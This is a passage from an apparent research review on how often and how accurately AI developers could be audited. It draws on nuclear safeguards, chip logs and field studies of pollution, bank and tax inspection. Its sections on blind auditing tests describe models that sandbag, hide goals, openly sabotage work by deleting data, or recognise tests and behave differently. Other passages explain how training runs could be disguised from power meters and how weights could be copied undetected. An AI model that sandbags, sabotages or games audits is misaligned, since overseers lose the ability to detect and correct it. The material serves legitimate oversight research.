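Ordinary audits could detect a secret return to development. Detecting a forbidden training run would require a check about once a month, which is too often for a full audit but feasible if the check covers only a sample of chip logs. Audits cannot catch the other two breaches in time, because even the least thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe take a few weeks, and the harm would happen before the auditors had finished.

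The critical time can also shrink. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Leaving the same three months to respond would then require 9 audits a year instead of 3 if the dates are known, or 13 instead of 4 if they are random.

### Continuous monitoring and prevention

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden training run is too late to serve as a warning if the developer has already trained and copied the model. He wants chips to report on their use continuously, or at least during training.

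A power meter might detect a training run without relying on the developer's chips. During training, the chips alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that checks for this rhythm. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data.

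The most effective disguise tested was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid training from up to 73% of the five-minute checks, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also made training take 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing. The method has not yet been shown to work on measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. A meter also cannot distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing.

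Preventive measures can lengthen the conversion time for stolen weights. If the servers holding a 1-terabyte model could send out only 1 megabit a second, copying it would take about 93 days instead of two hours. Monthly checks would then have a reasonable chance of catching the theft, unless the thief compressed the weights or carried them out on a disk. This limit would probably suit research servers better than servers that answer millions of customers.

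### What inspectors could verify, and how soon

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", and discusses three of the tools in detail:

- A database of public information about models and hardware is highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one soon without anyone's permission.
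- Voluntary reports by developers are moderately feasible. The IAEA's version lets countries report every month or quarter instead of once a year, but an AI version would depend on companies' goodwill.
- A complete list of the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility for now, because it would require a central body with the power to demand one.

This order is a problem for setting audit intervals because Krawec considers the hardware list the least feasible of the three, yet it is the closest counterpart to the nuclear inventories on which the IAEA's calculations depend. Public information might reveal a new data centre, but a company is unlikely to publish evidence of a training run that it wants to hide.

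Brundage thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because they depend on single companies such as ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects inspectors could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder. It might also be very difficult to discover that a company had disabled a safety feature because it slowed automated research. He suggests AI auditors might eventually help with such details, though nobody yet knows how well.

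In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but expected this to become possible with five years of serious effort. New verification features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, but separate devices attached to the network might take only months to design, build and install. The researchers were less confident about agreements on detecting and responding to computing emergencies, rating verification only a "maybe" even after five years of work. Agreements whose breaches leave the least time to respond may therefore be among the last that countries learn to verify.

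### How AI differs from nuclear material

An inventory can reveal stolen plutonium because some is missing, but it can't reveal copied model weights because the original stays in place. Shavit warns that people could copy the weights from a forbidden training run without detection and use the model on consumer hardware.

Research ideas are even harder to track. RAND, an American research institute, points out that they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Inspectors therefore cannot draw up a material balance for ideas.

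A limit for AI would also have to keep falling, because better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, whereas the IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades. If the computing needed halved every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after three years to stop an equally capable model, and inspectors would have to sample about eight times as many chips. A limit on training would also miss gains from using more computing power on each answer.

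Lower limits make secret data centres harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known chips does.

Progress in AI also speeds up further progress. *AI breakout time*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, notes that having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a country enrich the other half. But a model that is halfway to a dangerous ability may help researchers develop the rest, so estimates of the remaining time that ignore this help will tend to be too long.

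A company is easier to inspect than a country in some ways. A domestic regulator can require records and impose civil or criminal penalties without first going to the United Nations Security Council. If a court could stop a forbidden run within a week instead of a month, the critical time in the table would rise from 2 months to about 2.8, and the number of audits needed on known dates would fall from 12 a year to 9.

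That advantage disappears if a government is behind the violation. Shavit describes how a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to one secret run. Inspectors would probably miss the run if they checked only one company, so they would have to treat all the chips in the country as a single stock.

### Counting chips and checking logs

Defenders of the nuclear analogy reply that the chips and data centres behind AI are physical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a trained model is intangible but argues that developing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, most foreseeable problems in verifying rules on very large training runs would be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome.

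Harack and colleagues point out that because computing power is finite, each use that inspectors can account for leaves less for hidden projects. This allows a rough equivalent of the IAEA's material balance:

computing unaccounted for = total capacity − verified use − verified idle capacity.

At full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month. If inspectors could account for 98% of those operations, the remaining 2% would take 19 months to add up to 10²⁶. If they could account for only 90%, it would take less than four months. In a data centre ten times the size, 2% would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so a small percentage error can conceal a dangerous amount of computation, as it can conceal a dangerous amount of plutonium at the largest plants.

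The balance works only for chips that inspectors know about, so tracing most of the world's chips is not enough to rule out a secret run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. If 1% of these 4.5 million chips were hidden in one place and performed like H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 26 days at full speed.

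For known chips, logs could serve the same purpose as the IAEA's mailbox declarations. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would save their fingerprints before the owner knew which chips inspectors would sample. Harack and colleagues propose a similar use of cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix the contents of a record without revealing them. The developer could not later substitute a different record, because its code would not match. Inspectors would check the records inside a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure.

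This would protect trade secrets better than letting inspectors read everything on site, and developers might want a long delay before anyone opened the logs. But the delay uses up the critical time. If inspectors could open a log only 60 days after the developer filed it, they would be too late to stop the forbidden training run in the table.

Reliable logs also require trustworthy hardware. An owner with unlimited access to a chip could tamper with it, so Shavit's scheme still requires people to inspect chips physically. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and some newer ones would have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling.

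### Which parts of the method carry over

Working backwards from the critical time is the most useful part of the IAEA's method because it can rule out an audit interval without an estimate of how often developers cheat. Random sampling and advance declarations should also work for known chips. A regulator would have to recalculate quantities and intervals whenever training methods or chip supply changed substantially.

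Politicians would still have to decide what chance of detection is high enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, as well as seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

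If the critical time is too short for audits, governments could try to lengthen it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time* proposes limiting model abilities and chips so that a violator would need two to three years to reach a dangerous level of ability, partly because the true time might be one year when the estimate is three. If the true time were two years and governments took a year to respond, two audits a year on known dates would meet the 90% target.

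Reaching that position would be extremely difficult. The proposal would probably require developers to destroy the weights of some of their best models, including GPT-6. By its estimate, the best openly published models are only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Destroying closed models could therefore gain less than a year, and most of the remaining time would have to come from tight limits on chips.

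## Experiments and simulations of audit timing and accuracy

The calculations in earlier sections depend on how developers respond to the risk of an audit and how often auditors find the problems they look for. Social scientists have studied responses to audit risk in laboratory experiments with volunteers. AI researchers have measured how often auditors succeed by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them.

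### Inspection games with human players

According to the paradox of penalties, a larger penalty reduces inspections instead of violations. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls this the strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction on 196 people in Leipzig, who played for money. Each group had two players who could steal from each other and two inspectors who each watched one player. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to inspect and received 10 for catching a theft. A thief who was caught kept the 5 points but paid a penalty of either 6 or 25.

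Everyone played 30 rounds, with new groups each round. About half the participants played 15 rounds with the low penalty and then 15 with the high one, and the rest played in the reverse order. In equilibrium, players steal half the time whatever the penalty. Inspectors inspect 5/6 of the time when the penalty is low and 1/5 of the time when it is high. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds in each experiment.

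| | Penalty of 6 points | Penalty of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, observed | 54–72% | 33–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, observed | 48–64% | 31–56% |

The larger penalty reduced theft, which the equilibrium does not predict, and it reduced inspection much less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance. They conclude that punishment deters because people are not good enough at outguessing each other to cancel its effect. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also found that fines deterred violations in a laboratory inspection game, although standard theory predicted this result for their version of the game.

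These results suggest that raising penalties can help even when a regulator has made no binding promise about audits. But deterrence was less complete than the theory implies. In the high-penalty rounds of Rauhut and Junker's first experiment, inspectors checked 31% to 40% of the time, so stealing lost a player about 3 to 5 points on average, yet players still stole in a third or more of cases. A regulator that set its audit probability just above the theoretical threshold could therefore still expect some violations.

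Companies may calculate more carefully than volunteers do, since they have lawyers and far more at stake. The game also provides little evidence about timing or accuracy, because every inspection revealed any theft and each round was separate from the next.

### A simulation of twelve reports

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) varied the timing of audits in a simulation. In each of twelve rounds, a simulated company reports a percentage to a regulator and states how many cases it is based on. The rounds represent six-monthly reports under the EU's rules for large online platforms, so they cover six years.

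When auditors check a report, they learn the true figure. They flag the report if the gap is too large for sampling error to explain at the 95% level:

|reported − true| > 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the reported figure and n is the number of cases. Near 50%, the limit is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100.

The table shows when each audit policy first caught a company that overstated its figure by 5 points. The results are averages over 30 runs.

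| Audit policy | Audited rounds | Misreport in every round | Misreport only in rounds without a planned audit | Misreport in every round, based on 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5 | Round 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Periodic | 2, 5, 8 and 11 | Round 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Random | Four, drawn by lot | Round 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Periodic, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2, 5, 8 and 11 | Round 2.0 | Never | Round 2.0 |
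| Escalating | 4 and 8, then every round after a gap above 4 points | Round 4.0 | Never | Never |

When the company misreported in every round, the results mostly reflected the date of the first audit. Random audits were slightly lucky and caught the company earlier than round 1.6, the expected average for four audits drawn from twelve rounds. Periodic audits caught it later only because they began in round 2. If they had begun in round 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, they would have caught it in round 1.0 on average. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that random dates uncover a lasting breach sooner.

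Auditors caught the company later under the escalation policy than under the periodic one, but they then checked every remaining report. Four of the twelve reports went unaudited, compared with eight under the periodic policy.

A company that misreported only between planned audits avoided detection under every audit policy, including random audits, because it knew the dates in advance. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates private and tested two companies, one that misreported every time and one that guessed four audit dates and reported honestly on those. Auditors caught both in all 30 runs, the first in round 1.3 on average and the second in round 2.1.

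The second company had almost no chance of escaping, because it had to guess all four audit dates correctly and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds from twelve. A company that misreported just once, in a round chosen at random, would escape two times out of three. As in the theory of secret inspections, hiding the dates works much better against a violation that has to continue than against a single one.

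More audits made no difference when each report contained too few cases. With 100 cases, a 5-point gap is within the sampling error, so even an audit in every round would not have flagged it. For rates near 50%, a report needs at least 385 cases for a 5-point gap to exceed the sampling error. Requiring at least 500 cases per report therefore let auditors catch the company at their first visit, but the rule would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report.

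This supports setting a minimum amount of work for each AI audit before increasing the number of audits. Twelve short reviews that each test a model on a few tasks could all miss a gain that one larger review would detect.

Frequent audits also raised more false alarms. Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose reports varied by chance. In 200 runs, a single audit flagged the company 5% of the time, while four audits flagged it at least once in 16.5% of runs with periodic dates and 19.5% with random ones. A stricter standard of evidence cut the four-audit figures to 4% and 6.5%, but delayed detection of a company that always reported the most favourable of five estimates. With periodic audits, auditors caught that company in round 4.2 instead of 2.7, or nine months later at two reports a year.

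Burnat and Davidson did not specify what either side gains or loses, or calculate an equilibrium. Their simulated company follows a fixed rule and keeps misreporting after auditors catch it. The simulation therefore cannot show which kind of misreporting a real company would prefer or whether an audit policy would deter it. They chose the size of the misreport and the sample sizes to bring out particular weaknesses, not to match data from real companies. The simulated auditors also know the true figure exactly, which real AI auditors rarely do.

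### Blind tests of AI auditing

In a blind test, researchers give some models a flaw or a hidden ability and leave others harmless. Auditors must identify the affected models without knowing how many there are or what was done to them. Because the researchers know which models are affected, they can count the auditors' misses and false alarms, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. A team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed an ability during an evaluation.

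In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They were confident that only one of the five models, the other sandbagging model, should be deployed.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but dropped their suspicion of the one they had caught earlier. They also cleared one harmless model, so they finished with one of the two sandbagging models caught, as before, and two of the three harmless models wrongly flagged.

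The most useful method was to train a model briefly on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to an auditor who only needs to know whether a model can cross a capability threshold after further training. But Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities that researchers hid deliberately may be easier to restore than those a model hides on its own.

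The auditors did not have time to use this method on every task. Later analysis suggested that the method would probably have exposed the second sandbagging model too, although detection is easier once the answers are known. If the analysis is right, a longer audit would have achieved more than a second short one.

Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. A result of one out of two is statistically consistent with any rate from about 1% to 99%.

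The false alarms could be as serious a problem as the misses. If one model in ten were sandbagging, and auditors caught half of those but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless models, only about one in thirteen flagged models would be sandbagging. False alarms might be less common in practice, because the researchers deliberately made some harmless models look suspicious.

Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to openly sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. One human auditor, helped by an automated one, had two hours to examine these three models and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly.

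The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but left it out when summarising about 2,100 conversations for each model. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Success rates can be measured more precisely for automated auditors than for human teams, because an automated auditor can repeat a blind test from scratch, while a human team knows the answer after one attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Another agent, which looked for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review the many conversations it produced.

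*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted flaw. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Test | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
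| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Anthropic, single agent | 13% of attempts | Not reported |
| Anthropic, pooled agents | 42% of attempts | Not reported |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary conversation only | 35.5% of attempts | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts | Not measured |

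Auditors' success depended on whether the model concealed its flaw, how researchers had trained it and which tools the auditors had, so these results give no single value for the per-audit detection probability, d. In *AuditBench*, average success across the tools ranged from 22% on the hardest type of model to 51% on the easiest.

In all these tests, the auditors received the models they had to examine. Nobody has run a comparable test of whether auditors can find a secret training run or a safeguard that staff have quietly switched off.

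### Why the same test keeps missing the same flaws

The formula 1 − (1 − d)^n assumes that repeated audits are independent, and the *AuditBench* results show how far from independent they can be. Using only ordinary conversation, the automated auditor identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. In one type of model, it identified a bias against AI regulation in just 1 of 16 attempts.

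Suppose these three flaws are equally common. The average chance of finding a flaw in one attempt is 42%, and the formula gives an 89% chance of finding it in four. Calculated separately, the chances in four attempts are almost 100% for the first flaw, 71% for the second and 23% for the third, so the true average is 65%. Most of the later attempts only repeat what the first would have found.

Some of the repeated misses were errors of interpretation. One model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for flattery even though it had summaries that described the behaviour directly. A second audit by people with the same training and expectations could easily repeat such a mistake.

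Changing the method helped more than repeating it. The auditor found the bias against regulation in 15 of 16 attempts when using a tool that generated many different openings for the model's answers.

But a new method can make some behaviors easier to find and others harder. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor summaries of conversations from a separate testing program, it found the deferential habit in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them. It found the concern for animals in only 37, down from 60, partly because it relied on the summaries and explored less on its own.

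A regulator would therefore do better to use both methods than to replace one with the other. If attempts on a given flaw are independent, two attempts by ordinary conversation would succeed 73% of the time on average across these two flaws, compared with 85% for one attempt with each method.

### Models that recognise a test

Misses can also coincide because a model recognises that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier findings that frontier models can notice an evaluation and behave differently during it. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, one saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether a situation was real or a test. It still gave itself away, but Treutlein and colleagues say they have yet to test models that behave well whenever they notice an audit.

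How test recognition affects repeated audits depends on what the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises each test scenario independently with a probability of 90%, and misbehaves whenever it does not. Twenty different scenarios would then have an 88% chance of exposing it. If it instead recognises something that all the scenarios share, such as the auditor's writing style, running more of them would not expose it.

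Auditors can try to make their tests look more like ordinary use. A March 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduces a measure of how easy audit conversations are to tell apart from real ones, and uses it to study whether giving the auditor real deployment resources helps. Auditors can also examine records of real use, which contain no artificial scenario for the model to recognise. These records can show what a model has done, but not a dangerous ability that nobody has yet asked it to use.

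### When some breaches are invisible to the method

Suppose an audit method can never detect 40% of breaches and has an independent 60% chance of finding each of the others. Its average detection probability is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, close to the *AuditBench* result for ordinary conversation. After n audits, the chance of having found a lasting breach is

0.6 × (1 − 0.4^n).

| Number of audits | If all misses were independent | With 40% of breaches invisible |
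|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 58% |
| 12 | 99.5% | 60% |

The independence formula is accurate for a single audit, but by the fourth it overstates the chance of detection by 25 percentage points. Monthly audits for a year would give only a slightly higher chance of detection than four audits.

A second method could raise the limit. Suppose it can detect half of the breaches that the first method cannot, each with a 60% chance per audit, and no others. Two audits with each method would find 67% of breaches, compared with 58% for four audits with the first method alone.

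Invisible breaches also make a clean record less reassuring. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance that a developer has a lasting breach at 10%, and audits never raise false alarms. After twelve clean audits, that chance would fall to 0.05% if misses were independent across audits. If 40% of breaches were invisible, it would fall only to 4.3%, and further clean audits would hardly change it.

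The average detection rate of 36% may be a reasonable estimate for a threshold crossing that nobody planned. It is far too high for a deliberate violation if the developer knows the auditors' method, because the developer can choose a violation from the 40% that the method cannot detect. The chance of discovery is then zero, so no penalty will deter the developer.

Keeping the audit method secret can help even if the audit date is public. Suppose the regulator has two methods and, for every possible violation, at least one of them has a 60% chance of finding it. If the regulator picks between the methods with equal probability for each yearly audit, the developer faces at least a 30% chance of discovery whichever violation it chooses. If discovery cancels the gain, a penalty of about $233 million would be enough to deter a violation worth $100 million.

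## Field studies of inspection in other industries

Economists have measured how factories, banks and taxpayers respond to inspection. Regulators usually inspect the firms they suspect most, so simply comparing firms inspected often with firms inspected rarely would make inspection appear to cause bad behaviour. The best studies avoid this problem by using inspections assigned by lottery, a fixed calendar or a size limit.

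### A published monitoring calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet its limits on particle pollution. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites take readings on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year at a time. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure particle pollution on the other five days.

Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 of these sites was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particle level had been above the annual limit the previous month, and there was no gap when the level had been far below it. Counties therefore responded to the monitoring schedule mainly when they risked exceeding the limit.

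The calendar almost certainly caused the gap. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days when they would have taken readings. Local governments may have helped create the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy.

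More frequent monitoring removed most of the gap, even though the dates were still public. At sites with readings every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou detected a response at those far from any daily monitor. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a daily monitor cost about $41,000 a year and a one-day-in-six monitor about $21,000, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. The EPA had rejected random dates as too costly to administer, so the study shows that a predictable schedule invites gaming but not how much of it a secret schedule would prevent.

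This is a real counterpart to the simulated company that misreported only between planned audits. The 1.6% gap may be small partly because a city can't stop polluting for a day. Large gaps were more common in places with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can easily vary their output. An AI developer could hide a violation even more easily.

The people who run a monitor can also switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether air monitors stopped working when local governments were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 US monitors, they found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI regulator that relies on logs kept by developers should examine when gaps in those logs occur.

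### Random inspections of Indian factories

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, that tested whether more inspections would make factories cleaner. According to a page on the project by J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections. Each chosen plant was to receive one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

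Extra visits to randomly chosen plants more than doubled the inspection rate, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the worst might receive ten. The randomly assigned visits found fewer extreme violators.

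Suppose 5 plants in 100 pollute enough to risk a serious penalty. An inspector who made 100 visits at random would visit those plants about five times in total, but one who knew which plants they were could visit each of them ten times and have 50 visits left. The penalty for the other 95 plants is close to zero, so the deterrence condition fails for them no matter how often they are inspected.

The researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure comes from a model fitted to the trial data, so it is less certain than the trial result. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant was polluting and could have cut emissions further with better measurements. Better measurement had a similar effect in China, where Axbard and Deng (2024) found in *Informed Enforcement* that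 real-time air monitors led officials to act against more local firms, choose them better and reduce pollution.

The Gujarat trial is evidence against choosing firms to inspect at random, but not against choosing dates at random, since a regulator can pick a firm because it looks risky and still arrive unannounced. There are only a few frontier developers, so an AI regulator could audit all of them. Targeting would then mostly mean deciding which models, servers and teams to examine, and the regulator would need good information to do this well.

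### Changing who pays the auditor

Gujarat also requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who is supposed to take readings on three separate visits. As in Illinois, the plants normally choose and pay their own auditors. In an earlier trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years:

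- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a "back-check".
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

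Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

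The old system's rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it would have cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably never took them. Illinois's ban on paying auditors according to their findings may be similarly weak. However, audits of frontier developers will attract far more public attention than audits of Gujarati dye works.

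Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Both systems required three visits a year, which suggests that the gain came from better audits rather than more frequent ones.

Back-checks could also reveal violations that auditors missed, which Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives depend on. They work less well when each auditor has few clients. An auditor who files false reports on ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an auditor who files one report a year for a single AI client would wait five years on average for the first back-check. A regulator of a handful of developers would probably have to repeat part of every audit.

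Assigned auditors may not stay independent if the company they audit can pay them in other ways. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities whose pollution monitors are run by outside firms that the cities do not choose. It finds that cities bought other services from these firms, and that air pollution dropped around the time of these contracts. Rules for AI auditors would need to cover consulting work and other contracts as well as the audit fee.

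### Bank examinations every 12 or 18 months

US law requires examiners to visit most banks at least once every 12 months, but allows 18 months for small banks in good condition. The size limit was $250 million in assets from 1994 to 2006 and $500 million from 2007. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) compares otherwise similar healthy banks on either side of these limits. Examiners returned about 98 days sooner to banks just above the limit than to banks just below it.

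Shortening the interval between examinations by 100 days reduced the share of troubled loans by 0.64 percentage points, when the average was about 1%. It also raised the annual return on shareholders' equity by 1.68 points, from an average of about 12%. The effect on profits had disappeared two years later, but the share of troubled loans was still 0.43 points lower. A simple comparison of all the banks would not have shown these effects, because examiners visit troubled banks more often.

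An effect this large is surprising. In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, a comment on an earlier draft, Emmons (2012) asked whether larger banks might simply perform better. Rezende and Wu's comparison partly answers this, because the limit changed over time, so banks of the same size faced different rules in different years. Emmons also objected that the results cover only small American banks, and that if more frequent examinations were always better, examiners should be at banks permanently. The study compares only two intervals, so it cannot show the frequency beyond which more examinations stop helping.

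Even so, regulators have since made more banks eligible for the 18-month cycle. In 2018 they raised the asset limit from $1 billion to $3 billion and said that this should not appreciably increase the risk of failure, according to ABA Banking Journal (2018). The OCC, which regulates national banks, limits the longer cycle to banks with good ratings and enough capital, and can still examine any of them more often. But Rezende and Wu studied only banks that already met similar conditions, so if they are right, a longer interval can do harm even at banks with good ratings.

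There is less evidence on very large banks, which are closer to frontier developers in size and influence. Yilmaz (2023) found that large bank groups took more risk after a 2018 law eased their oversight. They also became more profitable and spent less on compliance. Because the law changed more than how often banks were examined, these effects cannot be attributed to frequency alone.

Two other studies look at how much attention supervisors give each bank:

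- *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares matched banks and finds that those with more supervisory attention held less risky loans and were less volatile, without growing more slowly or earning less.
- Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) analysed the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors and found that supervision had a significant effect on risk. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved staff towards the largest banks, and this raised the average risk across all banks.

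Of the banking research covered here, these two studies come closest to testing resident inspectors, but they are not very close, because they measure the amount of attention a bank receives, not whether examiners work permanently inside it. They give some reason to expect that embedded assessors at AI developers would reduce risk, but they do not address the worry that assessors will grow too friendly with the staff. Eisenbach and colleagues' result also suggests a drawback, since a team stationed at one developer is not available to check the others.

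### Behaviour after an audit

Some taxpayers might feel safe just after an audit because another one soon seems unlikely. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters, believing that no shell would land in the same place twice. The effect has appeared in several laboratory experiments.

British tax records provide a better test of the bomb-crater effect, in which people comply less after an audit because they think another is unlikely soon. Between 1998 and 2009, the tax authority audited more than 53,000 randomly chosen returns without telling the taxpayers that the choice was random. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, found no such effect. Reported tax rose for at least five years after an audit, and this increase came to 1.5 times the tax that the audits recovered directly.

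Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. Advani and colleagues conclude that audits work mainly by informing the tax authority, which can spot later underreporting more easily once it knows someone's true income. The effect faded quickly for types of income that vary a lot from year to year, because the information went out of date. Random audits in the United States had a similarly short-lived effect on income that nobody else reported to the authorities. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found that these audits influenced sophisticated taxpayers less.

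Companies may react differently from individuals. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations gradually became more aggressive in avoiding tax for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. This would make sense if they expected the next audit to be some way off. Frontier developers resemble these corporations more than they resemble self-employed people, so the finding is a reason to be careful with the quiet period after each inspection in Varas and colleagues' model, at least where the aim is to deter violations.

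The kind of audit matters too. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. About 3,000 had their 2014 return audited face to face, and almost 14,000 had theirs audited by mail. Because the audits were not random, the researchers compared the audited people with unaudited people who had similar incomes, reporting histories and risk scores. The table shows how much the audited people's reported tax changed afterwards.

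| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Up 42% over two years | Up 21% |
| By mail | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year |

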